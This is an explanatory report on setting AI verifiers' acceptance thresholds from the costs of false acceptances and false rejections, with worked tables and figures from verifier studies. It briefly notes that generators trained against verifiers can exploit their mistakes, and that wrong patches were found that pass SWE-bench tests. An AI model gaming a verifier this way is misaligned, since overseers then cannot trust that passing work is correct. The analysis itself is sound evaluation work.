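# Choosing Between Precision and Recall in AI Verification by the Cost of Each Error

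## What a verifier decides and the two ways it can be wrong

In automated verification, a program, model or fixed procedure called the *verifier* decides whether to accept an output as good enough or reject it. The output may be a proof, a code change, a citation or a diagnosis, and the model or person that produced it is the *generator*. In many tools, the verifier rejects an output by flagging it for human review. AI developers use verifiers to grade benchmarks, to filter what reaches users and to reward models during training, where the generator can pick up the verifier's mistakes.

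Verifiers make two kinds of mistakes, and for a given verifier, a setting that reduces one kind usually increases the other. A sensible choice of setting depends on how much harm each mistake does and on knowing which mistake a published figure measures. The usual terms make the second harder to work out than it should be.

### Four kinds of verifier

An *answer checker* grades responses to maths problems. It extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer, by matching the text, allowing a small numerical tolerance or testing whether the two are algebraically equivalent. A *unit test* runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A *proof checker* such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A *language model acting as judge* reads the output, sometimes alongside a reference answer, and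 gives a verdict.

Each of these tests something slightly different from correctness. An answer checker ignores the reasoning, so it passes a right answer reached by bad steps. Unit tests cover only the inputs their writer thought of. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, notes that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may fail to capture the intended problem. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) points out that even mature proof checkers have had bugs that let invalid proofs through.

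### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Some verifiers return only yes or no, while others return a *score*, a number meant to be higher for outputs more likely to be correct. The user then picks a *threshold* above which an output passes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts deterministic checkers, which give 0 or 1, with reward models, which give a continuous score. The user can also get a score from a yes-or-no judge by running it sixteen times and counting the yes votes.

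A *false acceptance* occurs when the verifier accepts a wrong output, and a *false rejection* when it rejects a correct one. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The two rates at a particular setting are the verifier's *operating point*. Neither rate depends directly on how common wrong outputs are, because each is calculated only from the wrong outputs or only from the correct ones. The *base rate*, which is the share of outputs that are wrong before any check, strongly affects how far an acceptance or a rejection can be trusted.

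Even a checker that users can't adjust has settings built into it. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four configurations of maths answer checkers, one of which treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in ten thousand. For numbers below 10,000, it rejected every answer that was off by one, but from 10,000 upwards it accepted every such answer. The same checker returned no verdict, because of crashes and similar failures, on 12.7% of the correct answers it was supposed to handle. A system that passes only outputs the checker explicitly approves will treat those cases as rejections.

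### A worked example

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are correct and 200 are faulty, so the base rate of faults is 20%. It has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5%.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Faulty outputs | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Four further figures follow from the table:

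- *Acceptance precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is 760/780, or 97.4%.
- *Acceptance recall*, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, is 760/800, or 95%.
- *Flag precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are really faulty, is 180/220, or 81.8%.
- *Flag recall*, the share of faulty outputs that the verifier flags, is 180/200, or 90%.

The two recalls are just the error rates turned round: acceptance recall is 1 minus the false rejection rate, and flag recall is 1 minus the false acceptance rate. The two precisions also involve the base rate. Writing *b* for the base rate, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate,

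acceptance precision = (1 − b)(1 − r) / [(1 − b)(1 − r) + b·a]

flag precision = b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + (1 − b)·r]

Suppose the generator improves until only 20 outputs in 1,000 are faulty, while the verifier keeps the same two error rates. It now accepts 931 correct outputs and 2 faulty ones, an acceptance precision of 99.8%. It flags 18 faulty outputs and 49 correct ones, so flag precision drops to 27%, meaning nearly three in four flags are mistaken.

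Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is also a poor guide because it can hide errors on the less common kind of claim. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) compared language models' verdicts on small logical claims with those of cvc5, an automated solver. The models agreed with the solver on 98.82% of the checks, but they accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver refuted, a false acceptance rate of 6.6%. These mistakes barely lowered the overall agreement because refuted claims were a minority of the checks.

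### Which class counts as positive

Machine-learning textbooks define precision and recall for whichever class they call "positive". In the spam-filter example on *Classification*, a page of Google's machine-learning course, the positive class is spam, so precision is the share of flagged emails that really are spam. Someone who applies the same convention to a code-review tool will treat a fault as positive. Research on answer checkers usually does the reverse and treats a correct answer as positive. As a result, "false positive" can mean opposite mistakes. Gupta and Joshi use it for a wrong answer that earns a reward, whereas *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* uses it for an objection to something correct.

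| Term | Where "positive" means correct | Where "positive" means faulty |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | False acceptance | False rejection |
| False negative | False rejection | False acceptance |
| Precision | Acceptance precision | Flag precision |
| Recall | Acceptance recall | Flag recall |

The difference has practical consequences as soon as someone tunes the verifier. Suppose that the verifier in the worked example gives a score, and that moving its threshold produces a stricter and a more lenient setting on the same 1,000 outputs:

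| Setting | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Faulty outputs accepted | Acceptance precision | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4% | 12% | 8 | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| Original | 10% | 5% | 20 | 97.4% | 81.8% |
| Lenient | 25% | 1% | 50 | 94.1% | 94.9% |

Two teams could truthfully report that they had tuned the verifier for precision and still have chosen different rows. A team that wants a bug finder with few mistaken flags will choose the bottom row, which lets 50 faults through instead of 20. A team that wants a filter that accepts few faulty proofs will choose the top row, which lets 8 through.

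Rule-based maths checkers show the same split. They seldom accept a wrong answer, so their acceptance precision is close to 100%. But Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in *TinyV* (2025) of 226,000 responses that such checkers had rejected, and 38.5% of these were correct, which means a flag precision of 61.5%. Because papers use different conventions, this report converts their error figures into false acceptance and false rejection from here on.

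### The ROC curve

Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest moves the verifier through a series of operating points. The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots acceptance recall against the false acceptance rate at each point. It starts at the bottom left, where the verifier rejects everything, and ends at the top right, where the verifier accepts everything. If the scores carried no information, the curve would be the diagonal between those corners. A perfect verifier would reach the top left corner, where it accepts every correct output and rejects every faulty one. The three settings in the table above are points on one ROC curve.

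Two numbers commonly summarize the curve. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. Because the area describes the whole curve and a user works at a single point on it, a verifier with a larger area can still be worse at the setting the user needs. *Youden's index* describes a single point. It is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which equals the point's height above the diagonal, and it is 0.85 at the original setting. The index treats a percentage point of either error as equally bad, an assumption that a threshold derived from actual costs does not need.

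Changing the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. A better verifier accepts fewer wrong outputs at the same false rejection rate, so a fair comparison of two verifiers fixes one error rate and measures the other. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares methods for judging written maths solutions this way, all running on the same deliberately weak model, gpt-oss-120b, with false rejections capped at 5%. On the Hard2Verify benchmark, a single language-model judge accepted 45.6% of the invalid solutions, voting over 16 samples accepted 30.8%, and OSVerify, which divides the checking between a "proposer" and a "validator", accepted 15.3%. The benchmark has only 37 valid solutions, so the cap allows a single false rejection and the exact percentages could easily shift, but the gaps are large. On the other two benchmarks in the comparison, the single judge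 could stay under the cap only by accepting everything.

Many verifiers offer only one operating point. If one of them has lower rates of both errors than another on the same outputs, it is better on those outputs, whatever the costs of the errors. If it has a lower rate of one error and a higher rate of the other, the two points alone cannot show whether it is better or merely stricter. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example of each case in *VerifierBench*. They asked AI agents to write checking programs for 222 tasks and ran the same models in different harnesses (the software that manages a model's tool use). Moving Qwen3.7 Plus from the common harness to Codex raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 82.6% to 92.1% but cut the share of valid solutions accepted from 57.6% to 34.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on both measures when it moved to Claude Code, but reasoning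 settings also differed between harnesses, so that gain cannot be attributed to the harness alone.

### Where existing verifiers start

Verifiers differ widely in their balance of precision and recall before anyone tunes them. Rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the main measurements. It tested three widely used checkers on answers to questions from four mathematical training datasets. Acceptance precision was at least 0.99 throughout. Acceptance recall, averaged over the four datasets, was 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93, so the checkers rejected 14%, 8% and 7% of correct answers. One checker rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

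Those figures come from older models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model from January 2025, generated the answers, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, labelled them, though its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. Huang and colleagues also found that recall fell as the generator became stronger, so the same checkers may well reject more correct answers from current models. The false acceptance rate depends on recall and the share of faulty outputs as well as on precision. At a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.93, a verifier accepts about 4% of faulty outputs when 200 in 1,000 are faulty, and about 18% when only 50 in 1,000 are.

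Many false rejections have trivial causes. When Xin rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, the four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and a full stop at the end of an answer could cause a rejection. These are not error rates for ordinary use, because real responses contain such variants in different proportions. But they suggest that better text handling would remove some false rejections without increasing false acceptances.

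Language-model judges more often err the other way, by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker did better on both errors, accepting no wrong answers and rejecting 10.4% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report these figures, citing *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That paper appeared in October 2025, so the language model is at least fourteen months old, and its error rates should not be taken as typical of language-model judges.

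A strict symbolic checker and a small language-model judge can err in opposite directions on the same responses. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the two in an audit of 400 responses. They disagreed on 59, and each time the checker rejected the response and the judge accepted it. The judge gave credit for unfinished work, while the checker rejected some correct answers because it could not parse them.

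Newer models are still lenient, though to varying degrees. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 expert-labelled proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 3.6% of the valid proofs but accepted 62.1% of the invalid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 6.0% and accepted 51.0%, while GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 21.1% and accepted 26.7%. The older GPT-5.2 made both errors more often than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are harder to rank because Claude is far more lenient, and a stricter setting might bring their results closer together. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* kept plausible proofs on which an automatic verifier had wavered, so error rates would probably be lower on a more ordinary mix.

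A verifier's type does not determine which kind of error it tends to make. Unit tests are as mechanical as answer checkers, but they tend to accept too much. Gupta and Joshi report that an attacker who searched repeatedly could find a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Checks written by language models tend to reject too much. The programs that 19 models wrote for Yin and colleagues rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one banking task, GPT-6-astra's checker rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that the task allowed. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, at least 87.9% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, and such programs have no threshold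 that would be useful to adjust.

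## Deriving the acceptance threshold from the costs of error

When a verifier gives a usable score, the costs of its two kinds of error determine where the threshold should go. The calculation takes a few lines, but estimating the costs and deciding who should estimate them are harder.

### The threshold formula

Suppose that an output is correct with probability *p*. Write C_FA for the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR for the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the output does harm only if it is wrong, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × C_FA. Rejecting it does harm only if it is correct, so the expected cost of rejecting is p × C_FR. Accepting is cheaper when

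(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_FR

Solving for *p* gives the rule. Accept when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

| C_FA : C_FR | Accept when the chance of being correct exceeds |
|---|---|
| 99:1 | 99% |
| 1:1 | 50% |
| 1:19 | 5% |

The standard source for this rule is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Only the ratio of the costs matters, so they can be in any common unit, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives to money. The rule sometimes requires choosing the less likely answer. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, and at a cost ratio of 1:19 a verifier should accept an output that is 90% likely to be wrong.

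Elkan's version also includes the costs and benefits of correct decisions. C_FA is then the *extra* cost of accepting a wrong output compared with rejecting it, and C_FR is the extra cost of rejecting a correct output compared with accepting it.

The formula needs calibrated probabilities, and many verifiers' scores are not calibrated. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, an example in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, illustrates the problem with data on 1,000 loan applicants. It treats approving a bad borrower as five times as costly as refusing a good one, so by the formula the lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 5/6, or 83%. An automated search for the threshold with the lowest total cost chose 98% instead. On test applicants, raising the threshold from the default 50% to 98% cut the total cost from 232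 to 134. The gap between 83% and 98% suggests that the model was overconfident, though the search may have been unreliable with so little data. As Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, such a search needs only scores that rank the cases well, so it can replace the formula when the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

### Where the base rate comes in

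The base rate does not appear in the formula because *p* already includes it. It reappears when the verifier supplies only evidence about an output, such as "12 of 16 votes in favour". Let *L* be the *likelihood ratio*, meaning how many times more common that evidence is among correct outputs than among faulty ones. With a base rate of faults *b*, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the output is correct:

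p / (1 − p) = L × (1 − b) / b

Substituting this into the threshold rule gives an equivalent one. Accept when

L > (C_FA / C_FR) × b / (1 − b)

At a cost ratio of 100:1, if 20% of outputs are faulty, the evidence must be 25 times as common among correct outputs as among faulty ones. If only 2% are faulty, a likelihood ratio of about 2 is enough. The required probability of correctness is 99% in both cases, but the better generator's outputs start at 98% rather than 80%. Costs and base rates are interchangeable here, as Ling and Sheng note. Doubling the odds that an output is faulty changes the rule in the same way as doubling C_FA.

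A user can apply the same reasoning to correct old probabilities when the base rate changes. Suppose a verifier learned its probabilities when 20% of outputs were faulty, and it gives an output a 95% chance of being correct. If half of all outputs are now faulty, Elkan's correction lowers that figure to 83%. At a cost ratio of 9:1, where the threshold is 90%, the decision changes from accept to reject. The correction assumes that faulty outputs have become more common but otherwise look the same, which may well be untrue after someone replaces the generator.

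For a verifier with known error rates, the average cost per output is

b × a × C_FA + (1 − b) × r × C_FR

where *a* and *r* are the false acceptance and false rejection rates, as before. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), which deals with checking the actions of AI agents before they run, expresses this as a weight on the false rejection rate of (1 − b) × C_FR / (b × C_FA). Youden's index sets the weight to 1. At a base rate of 20%, that is correct only if a false acceptance costs four times as much as a false rejection, and at 2% only if it costs 49 times as much.

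### Three settings at three cost ratios

Suppose a verifier with three settings checks 800 correct and 200 wrong outputs. The table gives the total cost of each setting and of the two policies that need no verifier, counting the less costly error as 1 unit.

| Setting | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Cost at 100:1 | Cost at 5:1 | Cost at 1:10 |
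|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 200 | 0 | 20,000 | 1,000 | **200** |
| Lenient | 20% | 2% | 40 | 16 | 4,016 | 216 | **200** |
| Middle | 5% | 10% | 10 | 80 | 1,080 | **130** | 810 |
| Strict | 1% | 40% | 2 | 320 | **520** | 330 | 3,202 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 8,000 |

The strict setting has the lowest error cost at 100:1, the middle one at 5:1 and the lenient one at 1:10. At 1:10, though, the lenient setting has the same error cost as accepting everything, so the verifier is not worth running.

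The ratios at which the best choice changes come from comparing neighbouring rows. Moving from middle to strict stops 8 wrong outputs and rejects another 240 correct ones, which is 30 correct outputs lost for each wrong one stopped. The strict setting is therefore worth it only if a false acceptance costs more than 30 times as much as a false rejection. The same calculation for each pair of neighbours gives the full set of ranges:

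| C_FA : C_FR | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1:10 | Accept everything |
| 1:10 to about 2:1 | Lenient |
| About 2:1 to 30:1 | Middle |
| 30:1 to 240:1 | Strict |
| Above 240:1 | Reject everything |

This method also works on published results. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results for six methods of judging whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone, all using the small model GPT-5-mini. If acceptance requires three votes, acceptance precision is 90.0% and acceptance recall is 93.3%. If it requires five, precision rises to 95.1% and recall falls to 67.4%. For every 100 tasks the agent actually completed, the stricter rule avoids about 7 false acceptances but adds about 26 false rejections. Requiring five votes is therefore better only if a false acceptance costs at least 3.8 times as much as a false rejection.

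### Why accuracy and F-scores are no substitute

If you choose the setting with the highest accuracy, you assume that both errors cost the same. In the example, accuracy is 94.4% at the lenient setting, 91.0% at the middle one and 67.8% at the strict one, so you would choose the lenient setting whatever the verifier was for. Relying on accuracy in this way is common. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, with a share above 50%.

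Many developers use the *F1 score* instead. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it is low whenever precision or recall is low, but verifiers with the same F1 can still make very different errors. *A review of the F-measure* (Christen et al., 2023) gives two sets of results on the same 1,000 cases, 300 of which are positive. If positive means correct, one verifier accepts 12 wrong outputs and rejects 105 correct ones, while the other accepts 148 wrong outputs and rejects 20 correct ones. Both have an F1 score of 0.769.

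Tuning for F1 also limits how high the threshold can be. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, with calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1 score. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot exceed 50%. If correct outputs are the positive class, a developer who tunes for F1 will accept any output that is more likely right than wrong, even where a cost ratio of 99:1 requires 99% certainty. If the scores carry no information, F1 is highest when the verifier accepts everything.

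The *F-beta score* appears to fix this by letting the user choose how much weight recall gets:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

When correct outputs are the positive class, this equals

(1 + β²) × TP / [(1 + β²) × TP + β² × FR + FA]

where TP, FR and FA are the numbers of correct acceptances, false rejections and false acceptances. A false rejection counts β² times as much as a false acceptance, so the natural way to build in a cost ratio of 40:1 is to set β² to 1/40. In the three-setting example, this gives the middle setting a score of 0.984 and the strict setting 0.980, so F-beta favours the middle setting. But at 40:1 the middle setting costs 480 and the strict one costs 400. F-beta goes wrong because it compares the weighted errors with the number of correct acceptances, which itself changes with the setting. Christen and colleagues make a related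 point about F1: the relative weight of precision and recall depends on the results of the verifier under test, when it should depend only on the problem.

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, show that the only type of measure consistent with decision theory is a sum of the frequencies of the four possible outcomes, each multiplied by a fixed value. They illustrate the danger of using other measures with an invented factory that sorts components into two types. Classifier B beats classifier A on accuracy (0.75 against 0.62) and on F1 (0.77 against 0.59). But B loses $3.50 per component while A earns $3.50, because one type of sorting mistake costs ten times as much as the other and B makes it more often.

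F-scores suit document search, where the number of irrelevant documents correctly left out doesn't matter, because F1 ignores that number. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, treat the F-beta weights as a statement of importance for cases where it isn't natural to think in terms of costs. For someone who has a cost estimate, a better option from their list is the *weighted error rate*, which multiplies each type of error by its cost, as the table of settings does.

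### Capping one error when harm has no agreed price

When nobody can quantify the harm, or the people involved don't agree on a figure, the usual alternative is to set a limit on one error rate and make the other as low as possible within it. This method comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In the three-setting example, a 5% limit on false acceptances leads to the middle setting, and a 1% limit leads to the strict one.

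The limit should apply to whichever error people find intolerable, which may be false rejection. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) caps false rejections of mathematical solutions at 5%, the same limit as in the earlier comparison of maths judges. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) limits both errors, but a single verifier may have no setting that satisfies both limits. None of the three settings in the example keeps both error rates at or below 5%, so a user who needs that would need a better verifier or further checks.

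A cap on the false acceptance rate has two advantages over a cost-based threshold. It needs no cost estimate, and the false acceptance rate stays the same when the base rate of faults changes, provided that the faulty outputs stay similar. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives a numerical example. Translated to verification, a threshold that minimizes total errors has a false acceptance rate of 25.7% when correct outputs are twice as common as faulty ones, while a threshold capped at 5% stays at 5%. Even with the 5% cap, the number of faulty outputs accepted rises with the base rate, from 10 when there are 200 faults to 25 when there are 500.

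*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, warns that if a developer adjusts the threshold until exactly 5% of test cases go wrong, the true rate may well be higher. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) proposes holding back a sample of known faulty outputs and choosing a threshold strict enough that the true rate will probably stay under the 5% cap. In the simplest version, the developer sets the threshold at the highest score that any faulty output in the sample received. If the sample has *n* outputs, the chance that the true false acceptance rate exceeds 5% is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *n* reaches 59.

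People also confuse the share of faulty outputs that a verifier accepts with the share of accepted outputs that are faulty. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024), from a team at BlackRock, sensibly recommends starting from the risks of the application and the risk tolerance of the people responsible for it, then turning these into tolerated error rates. But its example turns a tolerance of "only 5% hallucination" into a threshold at which 5% of hallucinated answers pass. If the tolerance refers to the share of accepted answers that are hallucinated, this threshold limits a different quantity. With a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 10%, 1.4% of accepted outputs are faulty when 20% of all outputs are faulty, and 5.3% when half are.

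A cap still implies a judgment about how much the harm matters. In the three-setting example, choosing strict over middle to meet a 1% limit means giving up 30 correct outputs for each extra fault stopped. People who say they cannot name a cost ratio can often say whether that exchange seems reasonable, and their answer puts a bound on the ratio.

### Estimating the two costs

Suppose a team uses a verifier to check code changes written by an AI agent. If the verifier accepts a faulty change, there is a 90% chance that a later test catches it and an engineer spends an hour undoing it. There is a 10% chance that the change reaches customers and creates 60 hours of work in total for them and the company. C_FA is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60, or 6.9 hours. If the verifier rejects a correct change, the agent tries again. The new attempt succeeds 80% of the time, with a six-minute delay. The other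 20% of the time, an engineer spends three hours writing the change by hand. C_FR is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3, or 0.68 hours. The ratio of C_FA to C_FR is about 10:1, so the threshold is 91%.

Each part of this estimate answers a question that applies to any verifier.

An accepted output may go to a person who will look at it again, to another program, or directly to the public. The cost estimate should include the cost of each path, weighted by its probability. Dyrland and colleagues do this for their factory, where a wrongly sorted component usually breaks the device and the customer usually gets a refund.

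The acceptance threshold depends on whether an error can be reversed. Without the later test, every faulty change would reach customers, raising C_FA to 60 hours and the threshold to 99%. Reversibility can also keep the harm from false rejections small. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* mentions agents that act speculatively, which can recover from a mistaken rejection by undoing a few steps.

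The threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose only 5 of the 60 hours fall on the company. If it ignores its customers' losses, C_FA drops to 1.4 hours and the threshold to 67%, so the company would choose a more lenient verifier and its customers would bear the added risk. The people affected may also disagree about how bad an outcome is. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can lead to death, a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients differ in how they weigh the two.

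C_FR depends on what happens after a rejection. If the agent could not retry and an engineer had to rewrite every rejected change, C_FR would be 3 hours and the threshold would fall to 70%. Rejection can also mean waiting for a busy reviewer or permanently losing a correct result.

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make. The team needs a working change whether the verifier accepts or rejects a faulty one, so the cost of producing the working change is the same either way and cancels out. Elkan warns of a similar mistake with lost profits, using the cost table that comes with the loan data in the scikit-learn example. The table charges the bank 1 unit for refusing a good customer and nothing for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome as a gain or loss from the position before the decision. On that basis, refusing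 anyone is worth 0, a good loan +1 and a bad loan −5. The ratio is still 5:1, so the original table gives the right threshold, but it gives wrong totals when someone compares groups with different shares of good customers. The threshold would be wrong if someone counted the lost profit both as a cost of refusing and as a benefit of approving, because that would double C_FR.

Costs can also differ from one output to the next. In Elkan's card-payment example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains $20. The bank should approve a $50 payment if the chance that it is legitimate exceeds 77%. For a $5,000 payment, the threshold is 98%. A code verifier could likewise use a higher threshold for a change to the payment system than for a change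 to a help page.

### How wrong the ratio can be

Cost estimates like these could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For the three-setting example, the next table compares the cost of the setting chosen using each estimated ratio with the cost of the best setting for the true ratio.

| Estimated C_FA : C_FR | Setting chosen | True ratio ten times lower | True ratio ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
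| 100:1 | Strict | 1.9 times the cost of the best choice (middle) | 2.9 times (reject everything) |
| 5:1 | Middle | 2.4 times (lenient) | 1.4 times (strict) |
| 1:10 | Lenient | 8.2 times (accept everything) | Lenient is still best |

To remain the best choice despite a tenfold error in the cost ratio in either direction, a setting would have to be best over a hundredfold range of ratios. The middle setting is best over only about a 14-fold range, and the lenient one over about a 21-fold range. In most cases, however, the wrong choice costs two or three times as much as the right one, far less than the error in the ratio. Running the lenient setting is a much more costly mistake when false rejections are 100 times as costly as false acceptances, because the verifier then rejects valuable outputs to prevent trivial harm.

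Small differences in assumed costs can also change which verifier comes out better. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tests language models that judge whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, and assigns a higher cost to a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence than to an ordinary wrong verdict. With those costs, a control layer that withholds more verdicts has the advantage on the fact-checking benchmark AVeriTeC. The advantage disappears when both errors are assigned the same cost.

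A rough cost estimate is still better than none. Dyrland and colleagues found that ranking classifiers by assumed values was correct more often than ranking them by F1, even when those values were off by almost 20% of the largest value at stake. This result is an average over many possible problems, so it does not guarantee a good ranking in any particular one.

When the costs are uncertain, Dyrland and colleagues recommend using the expected costs. Suppose a false rejection costs 1 unit, and a false acceptance is equally likely to cost 10 units or 1,000. The expected cost of a false acceptance is 505. In the three-setting example, rejecting everything then costs 800, while the strict setting costs 1,330. Someone who used the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 would have set the ratio at 100:1 and chosen the strict setting. The possibility of very large harm should raise the threshold more than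 intuition suggests.

Flores and colleagues address the case where a developer must choose between verifiers before anyone knows the exact cost ratio. They average each verifier's cost over the range of ratios that experts consider plausible. In a medical setting, that range might correspond to thresholds between 5% and 20%, because no clinician would use a threshold outside it.

### A verdict or a probability

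All of this assumes that whoever sets the threshold knows how the output will be used, but the developer of a verifier often doesn't. Philosophers of science debated the same problem in the 1950s, about scientists rather than verifiers.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that ethical judgments are part of scientific reasoning itself. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The threshold formula expresses the required strength of evidence as a number. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) applies the same idea to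 manufacturing and shows that, as expected, false acceptances fall and false rejections rise as the penalty for approving a bad process increases.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would take a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose that tests make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. This may be enough certainty to vaccinate pet monkeys but not children. If the scientist accepts or rejects the batch for both uses, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Using the stricter standard for both does not help, because it is too strict for the monkeys. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report a probability and let each user apply their own costs of error, or else make a separate decision for each use.

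Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and must therefore have judged the evidence for that hypothesis good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for the view. He also conceded that there was no satisfactory theory for assigning such probabilities, and that science does not look like this in practice, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws with no probability attached.

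Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's argument to machine learning. If researchers wrongly conclude from a benchmark that people's life outcomes are hard to predict, policy may be less effective. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms that do not work.

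Jeffrey's argument is very strong for a verifier with many users. Suppose a proof verifier gives a proof a 95% chance of being correct. A mathematician looking for ideas, with costs of 1:19, should read it. An archive that publishes only settled results, with costs of 99:1, should not accept it. A verifier that returns only "accept" or "reject" imposes one cost ratio on both, usually an unstated one. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) makes a similar case against medical AI that reports only the most likely diagnosis, and recommends safeguards to keep such labels from being recorded as facts without anyone noticing.

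Rudner's objection still matters for verifiers, but mostly as a question about how much to test. Suppose the developer has checked 40 outputs with scores near 95% and found 38 of them correct. The true share of correct outputs at that score could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. That range is precise enough for a user whose threshold is 50%, but close to useless for one whose threshold is 90%. How many outputs the developer should test before publishing the score therefore depends on how much harm the users' mistakes would do. A developer who publishes a probability still makes a value judgment, but a smaller one than a verdict would require, and can make it visible by publishing the test results alongside the score.

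Some verifiers cannot give a useful probability when asked for one. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, a simple judge that had to state its confidence as high, medium or low chose "high" for 95% to 100% of its verdicts and never chose "low". The vote counts from the same benchmark, used above, gave a usable score. When an automated system needs a yes or no, the developer can still follow Jeffrey's other suggestion and let each user enter a cost ratio. The verifier then calculates the threshold from that ratio and returns a verdict for that use.

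## When people must check what the verifier flags

If people have to check everything a verifier flags, their workload depends on the number of flags, including the wrong ones. The share of their checks that find a fault is the flag precision, the proportion of flagged outputs that are faulty. In the first worked example, flag precision fell from 81.8% to 27% when faults became rarer, and it can fall much further.

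### How the base rate limits flag precision

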